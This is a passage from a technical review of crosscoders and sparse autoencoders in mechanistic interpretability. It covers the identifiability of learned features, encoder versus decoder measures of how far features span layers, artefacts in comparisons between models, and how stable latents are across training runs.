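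Now suppose layer 6 keeps this vector and adds a new direction w, with a strength equal to r's activation. The correct dictionary can represent this by including w in r's decoder vector at layer 6. The rival can't include w in its decoder vector for p, because if p's true strength rises from 2 to 3 while r stays at 5, the rival's activation for p rises from 5 to 6 but the amount of w doesn't change. The same reasoning rules out q. The rival therefore needs a third latent for w, so it uses three active latents where the correct dictionary uses two. With k = 2, training on both layers excludes the rival.

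This works only if the layer is nonlinear, because r's strength is the smaller of x/0.6 and y/0.8, where (x, y) is the activation at layer 5. An MLP can compute this minimum with a single ReLU.

However, a different model could produce the same activations at both layers. Suppose layer 5 represents only p and q, and layer 6 computes a new feature that is active when both of them are, again with a strength equal to the smaller of x/0.6 and y/0.8. The correct dictionary is then the one with three active latents, but joint training would instead produce a dictionary containing r, a feature that the model doesn't have at layer 5.

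Language models seem to compute such combinations, and the "Estonia" latent that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 looks like one. So a nonlinear layer reduces the number of equally sparse dictionaries, but it favors the correct one only if the true features also give the sparsest joint description.

### Features that always fire together

Adding more layers can't separate "tree" from "sidewalk" if the two always appear together with the same strength, because one merged latent can write the sum of their vectors at every layer. This holds even if a layer is nonlinear. If layer 6 writes a new direction in proportion to "tree" alone, the merged latent can include that direction in its decoder vector, because it has the same activation as "tree".

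The positive results assume that this case does not occur. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails here because every combination that contains "tree" also contains "sidewalk". Nelson and colleagues' theorem, discussed below, likewise assumes that no two latents always co-occur.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends the problem to features where one implies the other but not the reverse, such as "dog" and "animal". Dorrell derives a condition that every optimum of an L1-penalized dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. Suppose two features are each sometimes off, and their directions have a positive cosine c. Then, among the inputs where the second feature is off, the first feature's activation must sometimes be as low as 1 − c times its overall average. Features with similar directions must therefore sometimes be off, or nearly off, together, because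 otherwise merging them would lower the loss.

The condition also applies to a crosscoder with the joint-length penalty and an ideal encoder, because it solves the same optimization problem on a longer vector. If joining layers lowers the cosine between two features from 0.6 to 0.3, the first feature only has to fall to 70% of its average instead of 40%. Some pairs that a single-layer dictionary would merge could therefore stay separate in the joined dictionary.

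But suppose "dog" is exactly zero whenever "animal" is off. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, so lowering the cosine can't help. Dorrell concludes that no optimal feature is active only when another is. Even if a model represented "animal" and "dog" as separate features at all its layers, an optimal dictionary of this kind would have to describe them in some other way, for example by splitting "animal" into "dog" and "other animals".

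### Results on several views of the same sources

Researchers have asked a similar question about data such as brain scans, where several instruments record the same process. Independent sources can't be recovered from one nonlinear mixture without further assumptions, but *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) proved that two views can be enough. In the simplest case, the first view is an invertible function of the sources, and the second is an invertible function of noisy versions of them. A classifier is trained to distinguish matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. With unlimited data and a suitable classifier, its internal functions recover each source up to an invertible transformation.

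The result requires the views to be sufficiently distinct, which roughly means that the distribution of each noisy source must change in enough ways as the original source changes. Gresele and colleagues point out that a second view identical to the first adds no information, and that their condition can't hold without noise.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, drop the independence assumption and let each view depend on only some of the sources. Their conclusion is weaker because the method recovers the shared sources only as a block. It identifies the information the views have in common but not which direction within the block belongs to which source. Views that share different subsets of the sources can divide the block further. In one of their examples, four views depend on a total of six sources, two of which appear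 in every view. Every set of views shares both, so comparing what the views share never separates them.

For a transformer, this suggests that comparing layers is most useful for distinguishing features that are present at different layers. If one feature exists at layers 3 to 7 and another at layers 5 to 12, some sets of layers contain only one of them. Two features that persist through the whole model always stay in the same block, so requiring features to persist helps least in telling them apart.

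The assumptions of these theorems also fit adjacent layers poorly:

| Assumption | Needed by | Does it hold for adjacent layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources are independent | Gresele and colleagues | No, related topics occur together |
| Each view is an invertible function of its sources | both | Not if a layer has more features than dimensions |
| Source values have a positive density almost everywhere | Yao and colleagues | No, most features are exactly zero on most tokens |
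| At least one view has noise that affects each source separately | Gresele and colleagues | Attention adds outside information, but not feature by feature; an MLP adds no noise |
| Views are sufficiently distinct | Gresele and colleagues | Doubtful, because each layer copies most of its input |

Comparing layers may still identify features despite these mismatches, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neither theorem uses sparsity, which crosscoders rely on and which might make up for some of the unmet assumptions. But the theorems as they stand can't justify a crosscoder.

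### Theorems about crosscoders themselves

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) include crosscoders in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main result is that a crosscoder with more latents than features can minimize an approximate loss without recovering any of the true features. They study features so rare that usually no more than one is active, and approximate the loss by summing the reconstruction error for each feature on its own. This approximate loss is zero whenever the crosscoder reconstructs every feature's vector, which many solutions do when there are more latents than features. In a synthetic test with four known features, they found a solution with almost no loss whose directions matched none of the four.

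They don't compare one layer with several, but counting equations gives no reason to expect that extra layers would help determine the features. Each extra layer adds one equation per feature and dimension, but it also adds one unknown decoder weight per latent and dimension, plus new encoder weights. If there are more latents than features, the new unknowns outnumber the new equations.

Their proposed remedy, feature anchoring, constrains some learned features to known directions. It improved recovery in their tests, but it requires the analyst to already know some correct directions.

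*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) has a more positive result about a different question. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder could, in principle, help prove that a model performs well. If the reconstruction error at one layer is at most ε and the next layer magnifies differences by at most a factor K, the error there is at most

K ε + (feature transition error)

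The last term, the transition error, is the distance between the model's next layer applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction and the crosscoder's reconstruction of that next layer. With K = 2, a starting error of 0.1 and a transition error of 0.05 per layer, the bound grows to 0.25, 0.55 and 1.15 over three layers. For full models, the bounds are still too loose to be informative. Even a tight bound would show only that this crosscoder describes the model well, and a crosscoder with different latents could satisfy the same bound.

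One experiment in the paper suggests that many such alternatives are possible. The team trained crosscoders on a small story-writing model and added a penalty that encourages each MLP neuron to respond mainly to one latent at a time. The largest latent's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. So crosscoders can differ this much in how they divide up the model's computation and still fit its activations about equally well. Because the penalty uses the model's MLP weights, it could help choose between these crosscoders, but only if real features seldom interact within a neuron.

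### Why simple encoders fall outside the guarantees

Even if the joined activations have only one correct code, the encoder has to find it. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet several conditions. For the latents active on any two observed inputs, a code and its reconstruction must have similar lengths. The latents must occur in varied combinations and strengths, and the reconstruction error must be small on every input. The disagreement between the SAEs then shrinks to zero along with that error. (While checking the proof in the Lean proof assistant, the team found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.)

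The usual encoder applies a single matrix multiplication and a cutoff, which generally isn't enough to find the best sparse code, because whether a latent should be active depends on which others are. The encoder therefore leaves errors that the theorem doesn't allow, even when the dictionary is good.

Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They trained two SAEs with simple encoders, allowing negative activations and penalizing overlapping directions. The SAEs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93, but on a given input only 49% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. When a standard sparse coding algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap was 91%. An encoder that refines its code over five steps raised the overlap to 99.7% and almost eliminated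 the reconstruction error.

On Pythia-160M, the same change lowered the reconstruction error but also reduced the overlap from 53% to 38%. The team suspects that training got stuck in different solutions. The theorem doesn't rule out this result, because with 40 active latents and inputs of length one, the constants in its proof require a reconstruction error below 10⁻³⁰, while the squared errors on Pythia were 0.15 to 0.18. The theorem helps identify what matters, but no SAE in these experiments comes close to meeting its conditions.

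A crosscoder's encoder is just as simple, and whether a second layer helps it depends again on linearity. If h₆ = A h₅, the encoder computes

E₅ h₅ + E₆ h₆ = (E₅ + E₆ A) h₅

before the offset and the ReLU. A single-layer encoder with the matrix E₅ + E₆A would do exactly the same, so the crosscoder can't find any code that an ordinary SAE couldn't.

A nonlinear layer may already compute what a simple encoder cannot. In the example with p, q and r, no simple encoder can compute r's strength from layer 5, because that strength is the smaller of two quantities. At layer 6, it is the component along w, which a crosscoder can read directly. The crosscoder can then subtract 0.6 times this value from x to get p, and 0.8 times this value from y to get q. Its encoder finds the entire code with one matrix multiplication, provided it gives weight to both layers.

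## Do crosscoder features depend on many layers or only appear to?

A crosscoder latent can read a layer through its encoder, help reconstruct it through its decoder, or both. Lindsey and colleagues judged how widely latents spread across layers from the lengths of their decoder vectors alone. In the standard crosscoders that *fmxcoders* examines, an average latent appears to span more than seven of eight layers when measured by decoder lengths, but its activation, which the encoder computes, depends on only about two.

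### Measuring spread in the decoder and the encoder

The team trained crosscoders on eight consecutive residual-stream layers from the middle of GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK in which the number of active latents can vary between tokens but must average k, here 64.

They scored each latent in two ways. Norm coherence uses the decoder. If r_ℓ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer ℓ, then

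norm coherence = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L) / (largest r_ℓ)

Functional coherence uses the encoder. The team set one layer's vector to zero at the crosscoder's input, recomputed the latent's activation, and recorded the average relative change s_ℓ. Then

functional coherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / (largest s_ℓ)

Both scores run from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally.

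Suppose a crosscoder covers layers 5 to 8 and one of its latents has an activation of 10 on every token where it fires:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder length | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Contribution to the activation | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation without this layer | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relative change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The norm coherence is 7.4 / 2.0 = 3.7, close to the maximum of 4. The functional coherence is 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25. The decoder writes this latent to all four layers, but the encoder detects it almost entirely from layer 5.

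The activation cutoff can distort the second score. If the layers contributed 7, 1, 1 and 1, and the latent needed a total of at least 9.5 to stay active, removing any one layer would switch it off. All four relative changes would be 1 and the functional coherence would be 4, even though layer 5 supplies most of the activation.

A more basic limit is that the test changes only the crosscoder's input. The language model runs as usual, so functional coherence measures how the crosscoder detects a latent, not which layers the model uses to compute the feature.

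### Why does the loss allow the gap?

A latent's decoder vectors are long at the layers its activation helps reconstruct. If a feature for tennis persists through eight layers, knowing that it is active helps reconstruct all eight, so its decoder vectors will be long at each of them, whichever layer the encoder used to detect it.

The loss doesn't depend on which layers the encoder uses, as long as the code is the same. Suppose the tennis feature has strength 4 at both layer 5 and layer 6. The encoder can get the feature's activation entirely from layer 5, entirely from layer 6, or half from each. The activation is 4 in every case, so the reconstruction and sparsity are identical. But the functional coherence is 1 for the first two encoders and 2 for the third.

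The same freedom exists whenever one layer is a linear function of another. For such layers, the loss does not determine functional coherence, which instead depends on accidents of training.

### Is reading one layer a defect?

*fmxcoders* treats low functional coherence as a failure to learn cross-layer features. This seems too strong for a feature that merely persists across layers. A clear reading from one layer is enough to detect such a feature, and the latent can still describe it correctly at every layer.

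Reading one layer would be a problem in two situations. The first is cross-layer superposition. In the earlier example of two MLPs, an encoder that reads only layer 5 can't tell feature A from feature B. If models often store features this way, a crosscoder whose latents mostly read one or two layers is missing many of them.

An encoder might also read from several layers to reduce noise. If two layers carry the same feature with independent errors, a well-trained encoder should use both. Most latents don't, which could mean either that the layers share most of their errors or that training failed to find the better encoder. Shared errors are likely when the residual stream copies them forward.

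Part of the evidence for calling it a defect is a set of examples. In one modified crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, latents with high functional coherence scores responded to verbs of advocacy (7.1), words for regret or failure (7.0) and US states and cities (6.9). Latents with a score of 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. But a digit is easy to recognize from the token itself, so a second layer would add little to a latent for digits. The pattern could reflect how hard each feature is to detect rather than a defect.

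### Adding assumptions about layers

The proposed remedy is the factorized masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, which makes two changes to the standard design.

In a standard crosscoder, each latent has independent weights for each layer. Factorization builds all of these weights from shared parts. In the simpler of the two versions the team tried, latents share a set of templates, each combining one direction in the residual stream with one profile across layers, such as "strong at layers 5 to 7, weak at layer 8". A latent's encoder weights are a weighted sum of these templates, and only the coefficients in that sum are learned separately for each latent. The decoder has its own set of templates. The tensor ring, the version used for the main results, also lets the effect of a layer profile vary between latents.

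This assumes that features follow a limited number of patterns across layers. At the sizes used in the main experiments, the restriction is milder than the term "low-rank" suggests. In GPT-2, a latent's encoder has 8 × 768 = 6,144 weights. The team chose the factor sizes to match the standard crosscoder's parameter count, which gives each latent 244 × 25 = 6,100 free parameters, so up to 6,100 of the 6,144 dimensions remain available. Factorization at this size probably matters more for how training moves between dictionaries than for which ones it rules out, since a change to a shared part alters many latents and layers at once.

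The second change, layer masking, rests on a much stronger assumption. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for each token, and the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that reads only one layer loses its entire activation 5% of the time. If its activation is normally z, the mean squared error in the activation is 0.05z². When masking affects a latent that reads eight equally informative layers, it usually removes only an eighth of the activation. The mean squared error for that latent is about 0.0084z², a sixth as large.

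Masking thus rewards latents for using redundant information, whether or not the model uses it. If all eight layers held identical copies of one vector, a masked crosscoder would still benefit from reading every copy. Its latents could then reach a functional coherence of 8, although seven of the layers would add no new information. A feature that exists at only one layer has no copies elsewhere to read when that layer is masked, so masking makes it harder to represent. The team says the masking probability controls how strongly training suppresses such local features.

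### Results on four models

On Pythia-410M, neither factorization nor masking alone raised a standard crosscoder's average functional coherence from about 2, but combining them raised it to roughly 4. The team explains this by arguing that masking can adjust the layers a latent already uses but can't extend the latent to new ones without shared weights. This explanation seems incomplete, because gradient descent updates an active latent's encoder weights at every unmasked layer, including layers it has barely used.

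Further tests on the same model suggest that masking determines the functional coherence of the factorized versions. Coherence rose steadily as the masking probability went from 0 to 10%. Without masking, it stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 even when the team cut the number of parameters to an eighth. That cut left each latent only 963 free parameters to set 8,192 encoder weights, but it didn't make latents read from more layers.

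Masking trains the crosscoder to be robust to the functional coherence test. With eight layers and a 5% masking probability, exactly one layer is missing on about 28% of training tokens, which is the same condition the test creates. We should therefore expect a higher score whatever the features are like, so the doubling is not independent evidence that masking finds more genuine cross-layer features.

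Sparse probing is a more independent check. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, the team picked the one latent that best separated the classes. They then measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on new examples. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
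|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorized crosscoder without masking did best on all four models. Masking lowered its scores by 5 to 9 points, but should have raised them if standard crosscoders do poorly at these tasks because they read too few layers. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But masking also lowered scores on all four models with the simpler factorization, and a drop in all eight comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

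Factorization also reduced the mean squared reconstruction error by half on GPT-2 and by 38% on Gemma 2 2B. This is odd because factorization only restricts the weights. Multiplying out the shared parts of a factorized crosscoder gives a standard crosscoder with exactly the same outputs, so the best standard crosscoder must fit the training data at least as well. Overfitting is unlikely with 300 to 500 million training tokens. The standard crosscoders had probably not come close to their best solution. All versions used the same fixed learning rate, which may have suited the factorized ones better. Training the standard crosscoders better might therefore close some of the gap in probing scores.

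The team also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the tokens that most activate each latent share a meaning or only a surface pattern. The number of latents with a clear shared meaning rose from 160 to 2,045 on GPT-2 and from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma 2 2B, and it at least tripled on the two Pythia models. But the number with a clear surface pattern also rose on every model except Gemma, and the team acknowledges that an inexpensive judge doesn't always make this distinction reliably. They compared only the standard crosscoder with the version that has both changes, so we can't tell from the counts which change was responsible. Given the probing results, it could well be factorization, which doesn't change functional coherence.

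### The penalty can decide whether layer-specific latents exist

The decoder can make a latent look spread across more layers than its encoder reads from, but it can also wrongly make a feature look as if it belongs to only one layer.

In the crosscoders that Delisle and Tan trained on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, only the sum penalty produced latents exclusive to one layer, meaning that the decoder vector at the other layer was less than a ninth as long. The number of such latents varied with the penalty's strength:

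| Strength of the sum penalty | Active latents per token | Exclusive to layer 12 | Exclusive to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| 0.010 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

On the same Pythia activations, 28% of latents are specific to one layer when the crosscoder is trained with the weakest sum penalty, and none are when it is trained with TopK, so neither figure is a straightforward fact about Pythia.

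The 28% also comes from an unusually dense dictionary, with 2,708 of 8,192 latents active on each token. At 63 active latents, close to the number most researchers use, only about 1% of latents were exclusive. These figures come from one random seed. Part of the imbalance between the layers may also be due to scale, because Delisle and Tan compared the vectors' lengths in the activations' original units. If residual stream activations are larger at layer 16, more latents will appear to belong there.

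When both inputs were copies of layer 12, however, the sum penalty produced no exclusive latents. It seems to produce them only when there is some real difference between the layers, which it can then exaggerate.

### False differences between two models

Researchers have studied this exaggeration most closely in crosscoders that compare two models. These crosscoders take activations from the same layer of a base model and of a version trained further, for example as a chatbot. A latent whose decoder vector is long for the chat model and close to zero for the base model appears to represent something that chat training added.

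Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder with the sum penalty, which they call an L1 crosscoder, produced 3,176 "chat-only" latents, whose vectors for the base model were at most a fifth as long as those for the chat model. Most of these latents represented something present in both models.

They identified two causes. One is complete shrinkage, in which a feature is weaker in the base model and the penalty pushes its vector there to zero. The same thing happened to the earlier feature that left a faint trace at layer 6. The base model's share of the feature then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

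In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose a feature is active in both models on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. The clearest description uses three latents, one for each case. But two latents, one for each model, give the same reconstruction and the same sum penalty. Both latents are active whenever the models share the feature, and each looks exclusive to its own model. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, favors the three-latent description if the dictionary has room for it.

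To detect these artefacts, the team developed a method called latent scaling. For each model, it multiplies the latent's activations by its chat direction and finds the scaling factor β that makes the result best fit the model's activations. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 and a direction of length one. If the chat model's activations have a component of 4 along that direction and the base model's have a component of 1, then β is 1 for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is 0.25, which shows that the feature is also present in the base model, even if the latent's base vector is zero.

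Repeating the fit separately on the crosscoder's errors and on its reconstructions distinguishes the causes. A high ratio in the errors indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructions indicates decoupling. A latent counted as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

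An intervention supported this. The team added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Using all latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response, so they captured the difference between the models equally well but divided it differently among their latents.

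In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the team took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by decoder length and split them in half. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking was useless, but a ranking by latent scaling worked nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained the important latents, but decoder length didn't identify them.

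### The opposite bias

BatchTopK has a bias of its own, toward shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific ones didn't increase. The bias seems to help by preventing false differences.

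It can also distort the exclusive latents that remain. In comparisons of Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. With artificial data, exclusive latents also fired more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for about 700 true features, but not when there were 4,096 latents for about 450. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent apparently has to cover several features to be worth including. To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became easier to interpret.

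*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) fixes in advance which latents are exclusive to one model. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. An exclusive latent is not computed from the other model's activations and does not help reconstruct them. In the paper's standard crosscoder, by contrast, even the 500 latents most biased toward Llama 3.1 8B had decoder vectors for Qwen3 8B that were typically about an eighth as long as their Llama decoder vectors.

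On artificial data with known features, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive features, especially when the dictionary was small. It also labeled more shared features as exclusive, as we would expect, since the exclusive latents have to represent something even if the models differ little. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they want to screen new models for unknown behavior, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

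In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 5% of the latents were reserved for features exclusive to one model. One of Qwen's exclusive latents controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese government's positions, and one of Llama's promoted American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. But most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Some of the narrower political features didn't appear when a smaller share of latents was reserved, and some were also missing from some training runs at 5%.

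The analyst thus decides how many latents end up exclusive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared, compared with 5% above. It studies models given narrow additional training, which changes them only slightly, and reports that earlier crosscoders fail to find these changes. The method also adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and only the reserved latents can reduce this loss. An 80% share is reasonable as a search strategy, but it can't serve as an estimate of how much the models differ.

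### What carries over from models to layers?

Shrinkage and decoupling follow from the loss, which has the same form whether a crosscoder joins two models or two layers, so both can make a persistent feature look specific to one layer. The 18-layer experiment used the sum penalty, so where a latent's decoder vectors fade abruptly, shrinkage may have removed a weak remainder of the feature. Latents with long decoder vectors at most layers are harder to attribute to the penalty, because it doesn't favor spreading a feature across layers.

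Latent scaling would need a change before it could check this. It assumes that a feature has the same direction in both inputs, which is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version but often false for two layers. If a feature turns by 60 degrees between layers without changing strength, the ratio is 0.5. If it turns by 90 degrees, the ratio is zero, and the test would wrongly conclude that the feature had gone. An analyst could instead find, for each layer, the vector v that best predicts the activations h from the latent's activation z:

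v = (sum of z h over tokens) / (sum of z² over tokens)

A long v at a layer where the decoder vector is near zero would suggest shrinkage or decoupling. Other features that occur on the same tokens could also produce a long v, so the analyst would need to account for them first.

Dedicated partitions carry over less well. Two models need only three groups of latents, but eight layers would need 36, one for each run of consecutive layers, or 255 if a feature can skip layers. Someone would have to choose the size of each group, and those choices would largely determine how many layers features appear to span.

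Layers have one advantage over pairs of models. The model computes later layers from earlier ones, so we can delete a latent's contribution at one layer and check whether its contributions at later layers disappear. If they do, the latent describes something that persists or has lasting effects, even if its functional coherence is 1.

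## Do crosscoders find the same features from one training run to the next?

The most direct evidence is in an appendix to Delisle and Tan's paper. They trained the same crosscoders from several random seeds and compared the latents. Adding a second layer raised the proportion of latents shared across seeds by about six percentage points, but almost none of the 50 most important latents recurred, with or without the second layer.

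### Two layers or two copies of one layer

Each crosscoder reconstructed two activation vectors per token from Pythia-1.4B, using 8,192 latents and the TopK rule with k = 64. The team trained every version with three seeds on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, in the same order each time. They matched latents by their joined decoder vectors, using the usual cosine threshold of 0.7.

| The crosscoder's two inputs | Sharing rate |
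|---|---|
| Layer 12 and layer 16 | 72.7% |
| Layer 12 twice | 66.8% |
| Layer 12 twice, with one component of the second copy doubled | 60.4% |
| Layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end of training | 69.7% |

The crosscoders' sharing rate of 72.7% is almost ten points higher than the 62.9% for Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAEs at layer 12. Layer 16 may not account for the whole gap, because the crosscoders also had twice as many weights as the SAEs and were trained on fewer tokens, in a fixed order. A crosscoder trained on two copies of layer 12 also has these differences, but its second input adds no information. Its sharing rate was 66.8%, which leaves 5.9 points that can be attributed to layer 16.

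This experiment gives only weak support even for that conclusion. In the third row, the second copy is a linear function of the first, so it adds no information either, but the sharing rate fell by 6.4 points. Rescaling a single direction changed the rate more than including layer 16 did.

It might also be easier to find the same features across runs at layer 16. In a separate test with SAEs on the same model, the sharing rate was 30.0% at layer 3 and 63.2% at layer 12. A crosscoder trained on two copies of layer 16 would show how much of the gain comes from the layer itself and how much from combining it with layer 12, but the team didn't train one.

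The answer also depends on the matching rule. Suppose two latents from different runs have a cosine of 0.6 at layer 12 and 0.75 at layer 16. If their decoder vectors are equally long at both layers, the joined cosine is 0.675 and they don't match. If the vectors are twice as long at layer 16, that layer gets four fifths of the weight, the joined cosine is 0.72, and they match. Delisle and Tan computed the cosines in the activations' original units, so a layer with larger activations counts for more.

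These results all come from one model and one pair of layers. The team averaged six comparisons per version, but these come from only three training runs, with each pair of runs compared in both directions.

### Why the most important latents rarely recur

Delisle and Tan ranked the latents by how much removing each one raised the reconstruction error. For layers 12 and 16, only 2.7% of the top 50 were shared, which is one or two latents. Picking 50 latents at random would have given about 36 shared latents. The overlap for two copies of layer 12 was also 2.7%.

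They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that early MLPs write into a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values draw attention to the tokens where they occur and depend little on the content of the text. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, they put more than 90% of the activations' variance along one direction, the first principal component.

A single latent could represent this direction, but so could many combinations of latents. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0) and a token has an activation of (100, 0, 0). One run might learn latents with directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0). With an activation of 100 each, they add up to (100, 0, 0), because the parts outside the dominant direction cancel. Another run might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which work as well. The cosine between any latent in the first run and any in the second is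 only 0.25, so none of them match. Delisle and Tan proved that a signal along one direction has infinitely many exact reconstructions of this kind under the TopK rule.

The example also shows why such latents rank so high. Removing one latent of the pair leaves an error of length 100, as large as the entire signal, because nothing cancels the other's sideways component.

A second layer doesn't help here, because the residual stream carries the massive activations forward and the two layers' dominant components vary together. The joined activations still vary mainly along one direction, and the crosscoder has the same freedom as an SAE.

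To remedy this, the team subtracts the dominant component from each input before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the sharing rate of the top 50 to 93.0% for layers 12 and 16 and to 91.3% for two copies of layer 12. These rates differ by less than one latent in 50, so the improvement doesn't come from adding a layer. Subtracting only the leading direction of the joined activations worked about as well, at 92.7% for layers 12 and 16. Subtracting a random direction from each input left the rate at 3.3%.

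The rest of the dictionary hardly changed. Across all latents, the sharing rate went from 72.7% to 71.8% for the two layers and from 66.8% to 67.2% for the two copies. This makes sense because in Delisle and Tan's SAEs only about 1% of latents were unstable pieces of the dominant direction.

Removing the dominant direction makes the comparison between layers a little cleaner. The version with a doubled component rose to 66.6%, almost the same as plain copies, while layers 12 and 16 stayed 4.6 points ahead of the copies. So there is probably a small real difference between the two pairs, though layer 16 being easier could still explain it.

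### Remedies that use a single layer

Delisle and Tan got similar improvements in ordinary SAEs. The table gives sharing rates before and after each change:

| Dictionary and change | Top 50 latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B SAE, dominant direction removed | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B SAE, latents along that direction left out of the ranking | 6.0% → 90.0% | unchanged |
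| Pythia-1.4B SAE, magnitude penalty | 10.0% → 94.0% | 62.5% → 71.8% |
| GPT-2 SAE, magnitude penalty | 6.4% → 94.9% | 45.8% → 57.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B crosscoder on layers 12 and 16, dominant direction removed | 2.7% → 93.0% | 72.7% → 71.8% |

The second row shows the result of skipping latents that point partly along the dominant direction when choosing the top 50, without any retraining. This does almost as well as removing the direction. Most of the jump in the top-50 rate therefore comes from selecting different latents, and the dictionary itself may be just as arbitrary as before.

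The magnitude penalty, which adds the older L1 penalty on total activation to the TopK objective, does change the dictionary. In the earlier example, the two slanted latents have a total activation of 200, while a single latent along the dominant direction has only 100, so the penalty favors the single latent. On GPT-2, the penalty had almost no effect on the number of active latents or the reconstruction error. On Pythia-1.4B, it raised the sharing rate across all latents by 9.3 points, more than adding layer 16 did, although this comparison used only two seeds.

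In practice, the penalty didn't reduce the dominant direction to a single latent. The number of GPT-2 latents that point partly along it grew from about 65 to about 1,300 per run, but 72% of these were shared, compared with 3% before. Outside the dominant direction, the average cosine between matched latents in the top 50 rose from 0.17 to 0.83. The penalty seems to make different runs divide up the activations in the same way, which is useful, but we can't infer from this whether the model divides them up that way too.

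A sharing rate should be reported with reconstruction error, because a strong penalty can produce a high sharing rate alongside poor reconstruction. At the highest setting on Pythia-1.4B, 92.8% of latents were shared, but only about eight were active per token. The SAE left 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, up from 23% without the penalty.

### Training length

Sharing rates also depend heavily on how long the dictionaries train. Lim and colleagues followed TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M through training and found that 15% of labeled latents were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at one billion. They labeled a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out latents that matched in only one, so the 76% is higher than the 64% they report for all latents. They also note that their runs saw the data in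 the same order, which probably made matching easier. Delisle and Tan's crosscoders also saw the data in the same order.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar rise under a stricter threshold. For SAEs with different starting weights, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.9 grew with training, reaching 19.8% after 200 million activations. For two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different data order, the share fell over training to 30.0%. Some of that pair's early agreement evidently came from their shared starting weights. Measurements after a short training run can therefore understate agreement between SAEs with different starting weights and overstate it between SAEs with the same ones.

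Training two crosscoders for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee that they converge to the same degree, which complicates the comparison between them. Delisle and Tan trained for up to 20,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, enough to use each of the three million tokens about 27 times. If the crosscoder on layers 12 and 16 learned faster than the one on two copies, its sharing rate could be 5.9 points higher at this stage and no higher later on. Measuring sharing rates at several points in training would show whether the gap lasts.

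### Many shared transcoder latents are copies of neurons

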